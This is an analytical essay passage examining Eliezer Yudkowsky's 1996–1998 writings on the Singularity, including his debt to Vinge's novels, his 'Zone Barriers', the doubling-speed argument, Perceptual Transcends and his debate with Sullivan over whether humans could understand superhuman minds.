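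On 2 December 1996 Yudkowsky wrote that reviving people from cryonic storage was a job for "the Powers (or even merely smarter humans)". In the same message he said that he had "looked into the Beyond" and experienced how incomprehensible it was. "The Beyond" is an ordinary phrase, but it probably comes from Vinge here, since "the Powers" appears in the same message. If so, Yudkowsky had changed its meaning, because in the novel people live in the Beyond and the minds that nobody can understand are mostly in the Transcend.

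He also called his website "The Low Beyond", after the region just above the Slow Zone. *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a guide to raising human intelligence through surgery, has a link at the top reading "Up to The Low Beyond". He created the page on 18 November 1996, but the surviving copy is a revision of 26 February 1999 that mentions his 1998 work on AI. He was therefore using the name by February 1999, but may not have been using it in 1996.

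By September 1998 Yudkowsky had turned "Transcend" into a technical term. "Singularity Analysis" defined the "Transcend Point" for an AI that rewrites its own code. More intelligence lets the AI make its code more efficient, and more efficient code makes it more intelligent. At the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence produces another at least as large, or at any rate large enough to keep the process going. One of his joking subtitles for "Coding a Transhuman AI" also used the idea: "Applied Theology 101: Fast Burn Transcendence".

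Vinge's Transcend is a place, and a civilisation has to travel there to become a Power. Yudkowsky's Transcend Point is a stage of development that an AI could reach on Earth. Reaching it depends on the AI's design and computing power rather than on where it is, which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's device. In the same document, Yudkowsky writes that a Power might be able to write a program for a Mac Plus, a 1980s home computer, that could start a Singularity. In Vinge's galaxy, no program could do that in the Slow Zone, even if a Power wrote it.

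The word "Power" also carried the assumption that people could not understand the being it described. Vinge could make this true of his Powers because he invented them, but someone who uses the word for a future AI has to show that it is true. The sentence Sullivan quoted asserts that people could not understand such an AI, and Sullivan replied that he had seen nothing to make this more than religious faith.

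### Yudkowsky's objection to Vinge's superhuman characters

Yudkowsky found Vinge's superhuman minds unconvincing. In his December 1996 message, he wrote that whenever he read about one, "I feel like I'm staring right through the page directly into Vinge's mind". He said the same of Charlie, the man made a genius by surgery in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, and of the Shadows and Vorlons, two ancient alien races in the television series *Babylon 5*. He wrote that every portrayal of a superhuman he had come across shared a blind spot that ordinary humans are born with.

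This is Campbell's complaint about Vinge's manuscript, applied to the books Vinge did publish. Vinge would have accepted much of it, since he advised writers to keep supermen offstage. But the complaint is too strong for weak superhumanity, where a mind is merely fast. An author can take a month to write a reply that a character makes in a second, look up whatever the character is supposed to know, and arrange the plot so that the character's guesses come true. These tricks don't help with a Power, which is meant to have thoughts the author could never have.

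Yudkowsky said that he knew this from experience. He considered himself an "Algernon", his term for someone with a mental enhancement that comes with a drawback, so he believed he had seen differences in intelligence from both sides. Years after first reading Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he was still finding things in it that he had missed. He had also spent days writing a program while taking Prozac, which he said switched off his creative abilities, and the program kept crashing. Once he had recovered, he fixed it in about fifteen minutes. He asked readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times.

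Neither experience supports as much as he wanted it to. He did find what he had missed in Hofstadter, and he understood the repaired program. Both cases suggest that a cleverer mind is quicker and notices more, but neither shows that others can't follow its finished work.

His objection also applies to his own picture of the Singularity, as he partly admitted. He wrote that he might be as wrong as his readers, but that the Singularity would be "at least" what he saw. This assumes that human imagination can only fall short of what is possible, when it can also exceed it. Vinge's characters in the Beyond, for example, travel faster than light, and if physics forbids that, no amount of intelligence will make it possible.

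Yudkowsky was still a keen reader of Vinge's books. In "Singularity Analysis", he complained that the Tines, the doglike aliens on whose planet much of *A Fire Upon the Deep* takes place, were boring compared with the Transcendents.

### Sixteen ways for humans and superintelligences to coexist

"Singularity Analysis" grew out of the 1998 colloquium on Vinge's idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson says he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. One of them, Michael Nielsen, suggested that superhuman minds might leave people alone because the two would want different things, much as people and bacteria share a planet.

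Yudkowsky responded with a list of sixteen "Zone Barriers", named after Vinge's Zones. He wanted to collect every reason superintelligences might ignore humanity, deal with it only to a limited extent, or preserve the world as it is. He described the list as covering "both plausible and science-fictional" ways to put humans and superintelligences in one "world/novel", so writers could use it too. He rated each barrier and usually named a novel that fits it. These are six of the barriers.

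| Zone Barrier | What would let humans carry on | Yudkowsky's rating | Novel he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Superintelligences find our universe inhospitable and leave it | Moderate probability | *Marooned in Realtime* |
| The Mortal/Singularity Compact | Each superintelligence gives a tiny share of its capacity to the race that created it | Low probability | *Permutation City* |
| The Embrace of Tides | Superintelligences prefer to live near neutron stars and black holes | Slightly plausible | *Heaven's Reach* |
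| Bottlenecks | Intelligence stops improving at a level not far above human | Slightly plausible | *Mother of Storms* |
| The Pause | One group takes control of the material world and halts progress for a thousand years | Very slightly plausible | *Aristoi* |
| Zones of Thought | Physical law prevents superhuman thought in most of the galaxy | Not plausible | *A Fire Upon the Deep* |

He rated two of the sixteen "moderate" and none higher. One was leakage, and the other was the possibility that a superintelligence might conclude that no goal is worth anything and stop acting. He didn't estimate the chance that at least one barrier would hold. Twelve or so small chances could add up to a considerable one, so readers can't infer his overall view of human survival from the ratings.

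Yudkowsky matches the Leakage barrier to *Marooned in Realtime*, but the match is loose. In his version the superintelligences leave, perhaps dropping a few artefacts, and humanity keeps an untouched world, whereas in the novel humanity has vanished and only people in stasis are left. He gives no argument for the "moderate" rating, and the barrier would fail if even one superintelligence stayed behind and wanted the Earth's matter. Vinge saw this difficulty in his reply to Nielsen. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but warned that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck in the same places as people.

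Vinge's neutron stars resemble the Embrace of Tides, an idea Yudkowsky took from the novelist David Brin. In Brin's galaxy, species grow fonder of strong gravity as they mature and eventually dive into black holes. Yudkowsky rated this idea above Vinge's Zones because it requires no new physical laws. Superintelligences need only have preferences about where to live, and the universe offers many kinds of place.

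The Compact is the most hopeful of the six and the most intricate. Each superintelligence would set aside a quintillionth of its capacity for its makers. Its reason would be that about one race in a quintillion might be able to check, before creating its own superintelligence, how earlier ones had behaved. Yudkowsky doubted the Pause, a human plan, because he did not think nanotechnology would be easy enough to program for one group to gain that much control.

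Yudkowsky mixes forecasting with literary criticism when he discusses bottlenecks. In the same entry, he calls them slightly plausible, "improbability verging on blasphemy" and a failure of imagination. He was annoyed with novelists who introduce superhuman characters but make them no smarter than a pulp hero, especially at the end of a book that could have finished with a Singularity. That may be a fair criticism of a novel, but an outcome can be likely even if it would make a dull ending. Elsewhere in the document he considers the possibility on its merits, accepting that More could be right about progress stalling near the human level, though he expects any stall to come earlier and last ten years at most.

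Yudkowsky admired the "wonderful audacity" of the Zones but could not see how they would happen outside science fiction. For fun, he invented an explanation for them. In it, Cloud People at the centre of the galaxy use up a substance that all thought requires, so nobody else can think there, and the Zones are one enormous mind. The Blight steals some of the substance, which lets it kill Old One and reach into the Beyond. Countermeasure either gets the Cloud People to smother the Blight or drains the substance from that part of the galaxy.

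Vinge had made a similar suggestion to Nielsen, that people might mistake a superhuman intelligence for a force of nature such as the Zones. Vinge's replies were online by 2 September, according to *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (Hanson, 1998). Yudkowsky marked his list as a response to Vinge and Nielsen, so he had probably seen the remark. He could also have got the idea from the novel, where Countermeasure moves the border of a Zone, which makes a reader wonder whether some mind put the border there.

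### Whether the novels gave him arguments

Yudkowsky rated the physics of *A Fire Upon the Deep* "not plausible", and Vinge thought so too. Yudkowsky could use the novel's vocabulary while rejecting its physics. His reasoning about the Transcend Point would be the same if he had called it something else and never read the novel.

If Yudkowsky took an argument from the fiction, it was probably the loop of self-improvement, which he credited to the novel's opening pages in his letter of 2000. But an author can make anything happen in a novel, so the story can't show that such a loop would work in reality. Yudkowsky turned to computer science to make that case. He discussed EURISKO, an earlier AI program that could not invent new fields to work in, and asked whether a program that understood its own design would overcome this limit.

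Yudkowsky did get possibilities from the novels. He associated leakage, one of his two highest-rated barriers, with *Marooned in Realtime*. He also drew a question from a problem Vinge had as a novelist, which was how to fit people and Powers into one story. In his list, Yudkowsky asked whether any of the solutions might be true. He tried to answer with claims about physics, computing and motives, and he judged most of the fictional solutions unlikely.

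Yudkowsky made the same distinction between Vinge and the Singularity itself. When Hanson said during the discussion that he had asked about Vinge's concept in particular, Yudkowsky replied that he was asking about "Earth's Singularity". Yudkowsky thought Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it.

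## The argument of "Staring into the Singularity"

Yudkowsky first made his case for the Singularity in "Staring into the Singularity", which he announced in November 1996. He kept revising the essay, and the version most readers know is *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), dated 27 May 2001. He changed his mind about several of its claims between those dates, so it matters which version a quotation comes from.

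Some of the 1996 wording survives because Yudkowsky quoted two passages on the Extropians list on 3 December 1996, one defining smartness and the other defining a "Perceptual Transcend". The passage on computing speed that opens the 2001 version is harder to date. Later writers have quoted it as a text of 1996, but Yudkowsky does not mention it in the announcement or in the December posts defending the essay. He also calls the definition of smartness "the first paragraph". If he meant the first paragraph of the whole essay, he added the opening on computing speed later, but he may have meant only the first paragraph of a section.

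### The speed argument

The 2001 version begins by supposing that computing speeds double every two years and asking what happens once computer-based AIs are doing the research. Papworth (2005) copied the next lines from Yudkowsky's site onto her blog, in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. In them, Yudkowsky writes that speed doubles every two years, then restates this as every two years of work, and then as every two *subjective* years of work, meaning years as the researchers experience them. When AIs do the research, doubling their speed lets them do two years' work in one. The next doubling therefore takes one year, and those after it take six months, three months and six weeks.

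The *n*th doubling takes 2/2ⁿ⁻¹ years, and the first *n* doublings together take 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time elapsed | Speed afterwards | Work done, in subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times the start | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times | 6 |
| 5th | 6 weeks | 3.875 years | 32 times | 10 |
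| 10th | 34 hours | 3.996 years | 1,024 times | 20 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 3.999996 years | 1,048,576 times | 40 |

The total approaches but never reaches four years, while the speed grows without limit. A mathematician would call this a singularity at the four-year mark. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made the same kind of argument in his 1985 article "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence".

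From the AIs' point of view, computers still double in speed every two years, as they did for human engineers, so the AIs need 40 subjective years of work to become a million times faster. Reaching infinite speed would take them an infinite number of subjective years. The argument therefore assumes that hardware can improve forever, which physics probably does not allow.

In a February 1995 talk reported by Broderick (2001) in *Excerpts from The Spike*, Vinge said that exponential growth in any one process eventually levels off. But a technology is usually a "superposition of saturating curves", he said, with a new process taking over as an old one fades, and he thought the trends in computing would last another three decades. Thirty years at human speed would allow 15 doublings. If AIs had all 15 still ahead of them, they would complete them in just under four years. They would then be running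 about 33,000 times faster than when they began, and would stop speeding up.

The argument also assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time. But someone has to build each new generation of computers, and a factory does not work faster when its designers think faster. If construction adds one month to every doubling, the first 20 doublings take about five years and eight months, and later ones take about a month each, so the speed never becomes infinite in a finite time. The delay removes the mathematical singularity, but computers still become a million times faster within six years, which is fast enough for most of what Vinge described.

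Rising difficulty is a more serious problem. Human engineers achieved the past doublings with the help of increasingly fast computers, so AIs might need more work for each doubling than the historical trend suggests. If every doubling takes *r* times as much work as the one before, the whole series takes 4/(2 − *r*) years. If *r* is 1.5, that is eight years. If *r* is 2, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, and speed keeps doubling every two years. If *r* is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

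*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* finds a similar threshold for the growth of knowledge. If computing power grows in proportion to the world's knowledge, progress is merely exponential. If it grows with the square of knowledge, progress becomes infinite in a finite time. The change from one to the other happens somewhere in between. Any power above 1 is enough, as long as returns keep increasing. When a quantity *W* grows at the rate *Wᵖ*, starting from 1, it becomes infinite at time 1/(*p* − 1) for every *p* greater than 1.

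Yudkowsky also calculates that computers will match the brain in 2021, using the speed of computers at the time, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power. He adds that he would like to do it sooner. If AIs had reached human level in 2021, the series would have ended in 2025. This did not happen, and Vinge had thought software would lag behind hardware, which was a reason to expect a delay. In December 1996 Yudkowsky seems to have expected the Singularity even earlier, because he said he hated any idea that concerned events after 2010.

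Papworth followed the passage with an old joke that Elvis impersonators were multiplying so quickly that they would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The joke is a fair objection to the date of 2021, which Yudkowsky got by extending a trend. It is a less fair objection to the series of doublings, because Yudkowsky explains why each doubling should come sooner than the last.

### Why speed is not enough

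Even if every assumption holds, the result is only Vinge's weak superhumanity. *What about the Singularity?*, a page on the University of Michigan's website, describes a mind that lives through more than 8,200 years while its makers are away for a weekend, much like Vinge's prisoner. That mind would still have only the kinds of thoughts that people can have.

Computer chess gives some evidence of how much greater speed improves ability. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) plotted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. Computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially, but the ratings rose almost linearly. On the scale used in chess, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time.

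This counts against the idea that a thousand times the speed makes a mind a thousand times as clever. But steady gains can still add up to a large advantage. A player rated 800 points higher should score about 99%, and gains of this sort were enough to carry programs past the world champion. In 1998 Yudkowsky made a similar point about the chess computer Deep Thought, which he took to show that enough brute-force search could produce a "qualitative" improvement.

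Yudkowsky did not consider speed very important in 1996. On 2 December he ranked the things worth working on, in order, as intelligence enhancement, nanotechnology, faster computers and AI. He thought faster computers were useless to people who could not program them, and he doubted that an unenhanced human could design an AI.

*What is Singularity* (2010), a blog page that appears to reproduce Singularity Institute material, offers a reason to begin with speed anyway. It says that discussions often focus on faster or bigger brains because these are easier to picture than smarter minds, which may be harder to discuss but no harder to build. The rest of Yudkowsky's essay is about smarter minds.

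### Smartness and Perceptual Transcends

In 1996, Yudkowsky defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He explains these in terms of "semantic primitives", the units of meaning that a mind handles directly. What seems simple in retrospect depends on which primitives a mind has, and what seems obvious depends on how it manipulates them. What it can comprehend depends on the larger structures its primitives can form, and what it can invent depends on how it manipulates those structures.

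Reading illustrates the difference between a primitive and a structure. For a child learning to read, a word is a structure built out of letters. A fluent reader takes in the word at once, as a primitive.

Yudkowsky compares the gap between inventing and comprehending to the gap between P and NP in computer science. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in a reasonable number. Most computer scientists think that checking is sometimes far easier than solving, though nobody has proved it. The comparison works against Yudkowsky's conclusion, because if comprehending is much easier than inventing, people might follow a great deal that they could never have thought of.

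He uses the definition to describe one way a mind could become better in kind. In a Perceptual Transcend, everything that was comprehensible becomes obvious in retrospect, and everything that was inventable becomes obvious. The structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. A mind one Transcend beyond ours would perceive all human knowledge "in a single flash of experience", as people now perceive a picture.

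This goes further than Vinge, who said that a dog's mind would gain nothing from a thousand years at high speed but did not say exactly what it lacked. Yudkowsky argues that it lacks the right primitives. The fast dog uses its extra computing power to have more thoughts of the same size, while a mind that has gone through a Transcend uses it to have larger ones.

Yudkowsky said a Transcend seemed "fairly easy to engineer", because with enough computing power a designer could automate any structure and turn it into a primitive. He did not explain how. People do something similar when they learn a skill, but it takes them years, and they learn only the patterns that turn out to matter. A designer who tried to automate every possible combination of human ideas would soon run out of computing power, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Choosing which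 structures are worth automating would require the intelligence the method is supposed to produce.

He admitted that it was an open question whether a mind could then invent a new layer of structures. If not, he thought one could still "hack up a Power" by arranging the new primitives in the old ways. In the worst case, machines would automate all progress without conscious creativity. He wrote that people could then always go back to being mortal, which assumes that they would still be able to choose.

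He called this a model of *a* Singularity, not *the* Singularity. He said he had invented the idea in about thirty seconds and expected the Powers to find something better, but that a single Transcend would be a Singularity for all practical purposes. The claim is reasonable if it is about prediction, since nobody can list what a mind would notice if it saw all human knowledge at once. It is weaker if it is about comprehension, because people already know everything the mind would see in that flash. Only what it built from that knowledge might be beyond them, and Yudkowsky wrote that human brains could simulate even those later primitives, though only "through billions of years of labor". Sullivan, whom he was answering, thought this meant the difference was one of time.

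### Large numbers and the magnifying glass

The essay also has a passage on very large numbers, meant to humble the reader. In the 2001 version, Yudkowsky builds up to Graham's number, which Ronald Graham devised as an upper limit on the answer to a problem in combinatorics. Yudkowsky may have added the passage later, since he does not mention it in the 1996 posts about the essay.

Ordinary notation is useless for a number this large, so mathematicians write it with arrows. One arrow stands for a power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows stand for a tower of powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes with 7,625,597,484,987 levels. With four arrows, 3↑↑↑↑3 is only the first of 64 steps. At each later step, the number of arrows between the two threes is the result of the previous step.

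A reader can follow this rule without any idea how big the result is. Yudkowsky argues that people understand words such as "infinite" and "transhuman" just as poorly. He is right that people can use a word without grasping what it refers to. But mathematicians do know some things about Graham's number, for instance that it is divisible by three and that its last digit is 7. They can work these out because they have the rule, and nobody has a rule for superhuman minds. The example shows that being unable to imagine something is only one kind of ignorance, and that people may still be able to reason about it.

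In *SI*, a post of 28 December, Yudkowsky (1996) made fun of people who imagine superintelligence by multiplying something familiar. A list member with an IQ of 160 had written that stupid people annoyed him daily, and wondered how an AI with an IQ of 1600 would keep its temper. Yudkowsky replied with a clergyman's description of Heaven as a city whose walls are 396,000 times higher than the Great Wall of China. He thought both men had failed to imagine anything new.

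The criticism is fair, but it also applies to his own argument from experience. Less than four weeks earlier, in his post of 2 December, he had asked readers to take the difference between his own slow and quick spells of programming and magnify it a few hundred times. He had also quoted a joke definition of a transhuman as a human staring into a magnifying glass. His defence was that others magnified their own abilities, while he magnified "the experienced comparision" between a lesser mind and a greater one.

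Yudkowsky set out the argument in three steps. He said he knew from reading Hofstadter that the work of a merely smarter human is "almost impossible to comprehend". He said designing software had taught him that being smarter in a field makes progress there vastly faster, and writing "Algernon's Law" had taught him that this also holds for intelligence enhancement. He concluded, "It follows that there will be a Singularity."

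The first step adds nothing to the conclusion, because the loop of self-improvement would work just as well if everyone understood Hofstadter perfectly. It supports a separate claim, that the minds produced by the loop would be hard to understand. Yudkowsky could not match Hofstadter and inferred that a superhuman mind would be much further out of reach. The inference has some force, because even a small difference between two human minds can matter a great deal. But "a few hundred times" has no clear meaning, because intelligence tests rank people against each other and do not measure an amount of intelligence that could be multiplied. The gap between a reader and Hofstadter also does not show whether such gaps keep widening, and Sullivan suggested that they might level off.

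For the second step, Yudkowsky gave the example of the Java virtual machine, the program that runs code written in Java. He thought it would run faster, and would not need a separate program to check the code, if its designers had given each type of data its own stack. This seemed obvious to him, but he was improving an existing design, and by his own definition, seeing what is obvious in retrospect is easier than inventing.

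The conclusion depends most on the third step, which has the least support. Yudkowsky said that with "Algernon's Law" he had "already cracked" the problem of raising intelligence. But to show that the process reinforces itself, someone would have to use such a method to produce a smarter person, who then improved the method. He does not report that anyone had done this, and even one success would not show that the gains continue.

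He ended the post by telling his critics that every argument they could make against the Singularity came from a "merely human mind", which is also true of every argument for it, including his. He seems to have noticed the problem, because the next day he conceded that his statements had sounded like pure faith and offered the Perceptual Transcend as a model.

### The Interim Meaning of Life

The essay's practical conclusion is the "Interim Meaning of Life", which Yudkowsky summarized in the announcement as getting to the Singularity as fast as possible. He explained his reasoning in the post of 3 December.

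Yudkowsky wrote that most goals serve other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. If a tissue is already within reach, there is no reason to cross the room. He thought nearly all human goals ultimately come from evolution or an unquestioned upbringing, and that neither could justify them. A true meaning of life would be a goal that justified itself and depended on no other, much as a First Cause would have no cause. He had not been able to find one, so he adopted a provisional goal, "Find the Meaning via Singularity", assuming that smarter minds could solve the problem.

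The argument offers an ingenious way to act under uncertainty, because a person who does not know what is worth doing can still see a point in finding out. It assumes that there is an answer, that greater intelligence would find it, and that the minds that found it would act on it. Yudkowsky argued for all three assumptions as part of his views on what superhuman minds would want.

Even if Yudkowsky was right about all of this, it is a reason to hurry only if the Singularity would probably turn out well or waiting would do harm.

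On 2 December he had suggested both kinds of reason. He divided problems into those that people must solve before the Singularity, such as how to build an AI, and those they could leave until afterwards. He put whether the Singularity is a good thing and whether the Powers will be ethical in the second group, and wrote that people needed answers to these only insofar as they affected what to do now. But whether the Singularity is good plainly affects whether to hurry towards it, so by his own test that question belongs in the first group. He answered it "Almost certainly", which is a prediction about the world after the Singularity, made in support of an essay that was meant to show that discussing that world is futile.

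A passing remark by Yudkowsky about nanotechnology contains a better reason to hurry. He expected nanotechnology to turn the Earth into "gray goo", a mass of machines that copy themselves until nothing else is left. If people will destroy themselves unless smarter minds arrive first, they have a reason to hurry even if they know little about those minds. Yudkowsky made the remark only to explain why he ranked intelligence enhancement first. Unlike "almost certainly", the prediction is consistent with Vinge's thesis, because it concerns technology before the Singularity.

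Yudkowsky wanted to bring about superhuman intelligence sooner, a conclusion Vinge did not draw. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge asked whether people could avoid creating it and, if not, whether they could guide events so as to survive. He thought competition would probably make it unavoidable, which is a reason to prepare for it.

| Claim | What Vinge had said | What Yudkowsky added |
|---|---|---|
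| Faster minds will speed up their own improvement | Each round takes less time than the last | A numerical series of doublings, similar to Solomonoff's |
| Some minds are better in kind, not only faster | The example of the dog | A definition of smartness, and the Perceptual Transcend as a mechanism |
| People cannot understand such minds | Comparisons with animals | His experience of reading Hofstadter, and the large numbers |
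| There is no point in discussing life after the Singularity | People should still make their "best guesses" | A ban on the subject, except for his own assurances |
| People should reach the Singularity as fast as possible | Nothing of the kind | The whole claim |

### What he thought was wrong with it by 1998

In September 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong. He did not list them, but he described an error of motive. His new dream had been "suspiciously malleable" to his own desires, because he had assumed that ethical Powers would let him survive and become one of them. He gave himself some credit for telling people to worry about reaching the Singularity instead of describing the Utopia that would follow.

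Yudkowsky still argued for haste and gave a new reason for it. He wrote that some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, and asked why the choice should be put off, even if it could be. One answer is that a later generation might be better prepared.

In "Singularity Analysis", which he announced the same day, he also replaced the speed argument with the loop of intelligence and efficiency that leads to the Transcend Point. In the short term, the AI's computing power is fixed or has a definite limit, and hardware matters only after months of ordinary progress or once the AI is clever enough to improve technology. Runaway improvement no longer depends on computers doubling in speed, and it can stall if better code stops producing enough extra intelligence. He said the process might continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out far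 above the human level, depending on whom one asked.

Yudkowsky also changed his account of how a smarter mind would think. In 1996 he described it as fusing complicated ideas into single units. In 1998 he gave more attention to the reverse, the ability to break an idea instantly into its parts and think in terms of those parts. Six billion people might know a trillion words between them, he wrote, and still learn less than an AI that had heard a hundred words and worked out the concept of a letter. The example is easy to understand, which fits his statement in the document that he was not advocating "unknowability".

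Many years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a mind improves when it uses its gains in intelligence to improve itself. In the series of doublings that opens "Staring into the Singularity", he had skipped this question and assumed that the returns never fall.

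## Whether humans could understand a superhuman mind

Sullivan's objection to "Staring into the Singularity" rests on a result from the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and symbol, a table lists which symbol the machine writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. Turing proved that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that other machine. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a universal machine can do any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can do.

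A person with a pencil, paper and patience can work through such a table. From this, Sullivan argued in his post of 29 November 1996 that Powers would have no thoughts that people were by nature unable to understand. One can set out his reasoning in five steps:

1. People, or many of them, can act as universal machines.
2. The universe seems to work like a complicated clock, perhaps with some dice in it to allow for quantum mechanics. A universal machine could therefore carry out any process in it, leaving aside the question of why the universe exists at all.
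3. A person with enough time and paper could carry out the same processes.
4. Anyone who can carry out a process can come to understand it.
5. A Power could therefore do nothing that an open-minded person could not understand, "given time and data".

Sullivan does not state the fourth step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

He compared the gap between people and Powers to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. A difference in kind would be more like the gap between a computer and a wristwatch, and he had seen nothing to suggest such a gap above human beings. He granted that some ideas might have too many parts for human memory to hold, but he considered this a difference in size.

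Sullivan argued against Yudkowsky's Perceptual Transcends using a picture from Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In the picture, a square stands for all truths, and a branching tree inside it stands for the truths a mechanical procedure can reach. Sullivan used the tree to represent everything people have learned. A Power might find every existing branch obvious from birth and reach the next few layers sooner than people would, but it would still be inside the same square. He called his conclusion a "very vague thesis" and added that, if it was wrong, he might never know.

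In July 1998 Sullivan accused believers in superintelligence of inconsistency. He said they relied on the Church–Turing thesis to argue that a machine could think, then assumed that the machine would do something no Turing machine can do. Hanson referred another list member, who couldn't follow the argument, to an essay Sullivan had put online. The accusation fits one of Yudkowsky's hopes, that a Power might solve the "First Cause", the question of why anything exists, but it doesn't fit Vinge, who told Sullivan in his 1998 replies to critics that he did not expect superhuman minds to work out first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

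The weak point is the unstated assumption that being able to carry out a process is enough to understand it. Very simple devices can be universal. In 1962 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky designed a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, so its table of rules has at most 28 entries. With enough tape and time, it could carry out every computation that a Power could, yet nobody supposes that it would understand any of them. If people can understand more than Minsky's machine can, their advantage must come from something other than universality.

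### The complexity barrier

Yudkowsky rejected this step in "Singularity Analysis". He called Sullivan's view a concisely stated mathematical theory that was "flat wrong", which he said was much better than being "not even wrong". He thought some processes are beyond the understanding of a human brain, a limit he called the complexity barrier.

Yudkowsky asked readers to consider a computable process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than 10¹⁸ states can produce. With unlimited paper and time, a person could work through it step by step. But the brain has only about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so it could not represent the process as a whole. The person would understand small pieces without ever noticing the larger pattern they formed. He compared the person to the silicon atoms in a computer chip, which do not understand the chip.

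States and synapses can be compared in bits. A machine with two symbols has two table entries for each state, or 2 × 10¹⁸ entries here. Each entry takes one bit for the symbol to write, one for the direction to move and about 60 for the next state, because 2⁶⁰ is roughly 10¹⁸. The table therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ bits. If a synapse stores one bit, the table is about a million times too large for a brain. Even at ten bits per synapse, it would be more than 100,000 times too large.

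This shows that some processes are too large for a human mind to hold, but Sullivan had already granted that. The computers in his example differ in memory by a factor of 4,096, and Yudkowsky's example makes the same comparison with a larger factor. A mind with a few million times as many synapses could hold the table, but it couldn't hold a process with 10²⁴ states. Every finite mind has such a limit, so the arithmetic gives no reason to draw a line between humans and all Powers.

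A difference in size can still matter as much as a difference in kind. Someone who could hold only one word in mind at a time could read a novel aloud and understand none of it, although this reader would differ from others only in memory. Paper would not help much, because the reader could take in only one word of any note at a time. This counts against Sullivan's assumption that time and paper could make up for a small memory.

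Another weakness of Yudkowsky's example is that a process can be impossible to summarize and still contain nothing to understand. A record of 10²⁰ coin tosses would almost certainly meet his condition, but a reader who knew only that it recorded coin tosses would miss nothing of interest. Conversely, nobody can list the positions of the more than 10²² molecules in a litre of air, but an engineer can do a great deal with the air's temperature and pressure. To show that people would miss something important about a superhuman mind, Yudkowsky needed a process whose large-scale structure matters and has no useful summary, and he did not give an example of one.

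He also doubted that the real Singularity would involve processes this large, so he made a second argument, about short programs. To get the most computing out of the least code, a programmer replaces every regularity with something shorter, which leaves less pattern for a reader to recognize. A well-compressed file looks like noise. Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently intelligent author could write a program short enough for a human brain to hold in full, but with important properties too complicated for a human to grasp. Even a model with a few dozen parts might be too complicated to understand if the parts interacted in enough ways and on enough levels.

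Mathematics gives this argument some support. A two-symbol Turing machine with five states has a table of only ten entries. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody proved until 2024 that this was the longest run of any five-state machine that stops. Facts about a tiny program can be far harder to discover than the program is to read. But people did prove this one with the help of computers, so it doesn't show that such facts are beyond human reach.

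Yudkowsky's best point against Sullivan does not depend on size. He wrote that a dog might learn to push a Turing machine's tokens around without understanding them, and that if he simulated all of a reader's neurons by hand, he would probably never glimpse the reader's thoughts. The philosopher John Searle had used a similar case in 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle concluded that a computer following the rules would not understand Chinese either. To refute Sullivan's fourth step, Yudkowsky needed only the more modest claim that the man doesn't understand Chinese.

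Without that step, Sullivan's conclusion is unsupported, but it may still be true. People understand many things without simulating them. Astronomers, for example, know why stars shine, although no one could follow a star atom by atom. People might likewise understand a Power through a good theory or a patient explanation. Yudkowsky's argument does not rule this out, because it is about people who have only the steps to work from.

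Yudkowsky also conceded that the behaviour of superhuman minds, as humans would see it, might "obey a few simple rules that anyone can understand". He thought he might even bet on it, because the basic questions about humanity's fate seemed to him to have yes-or-no answers. Such questions can still be hard to answer, though, and he did not claim to know which answers were right. The concession matters for Vinge's thesis because it means the complexity barrier concerns how such minds work inside and leaves open whether people could predict what they do.

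### The simplicity barrier

Yudkowsky called his other barrier the simplicity barrier, or "foundation loss". People make some assumptions so basic that they don't notice making them. He thought these would stop being true after the Singularity, and any reasoning built on them would then fail.

People usually imagine the future by altering the present, so when they ask how the Singularity will change their world, anything they don't think about stays the same. Yudkowsky argued that how much of a thing survives depends on how intelligent its makers are and how much control they have. People who write a constitution have little control over a society and change only part of it. Programmers have nearly complete control over their code, and Yudkowsky had deleted whole programs of his own after having a good idea. A superintelligence would have even more control and would never get bored, so it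 would have no reason to alter things rather than rebuild them from scratch. An old feature would survive only if the superintelligence would have invented it anyway.

He therefore concluded that anyone who makes a claim about life after the Singularity must be able to explain it to a "blank-slate AI", one that takes nothing about human life for granted. He also named three foundations that he said would definitely disappear.

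| Foundation | What depends on it | Why Yudkowsky expected it to go |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Bodies and the drives to survive and reproduce | Superintelligent design would do better, and would select for usefulness instead of reproduction |
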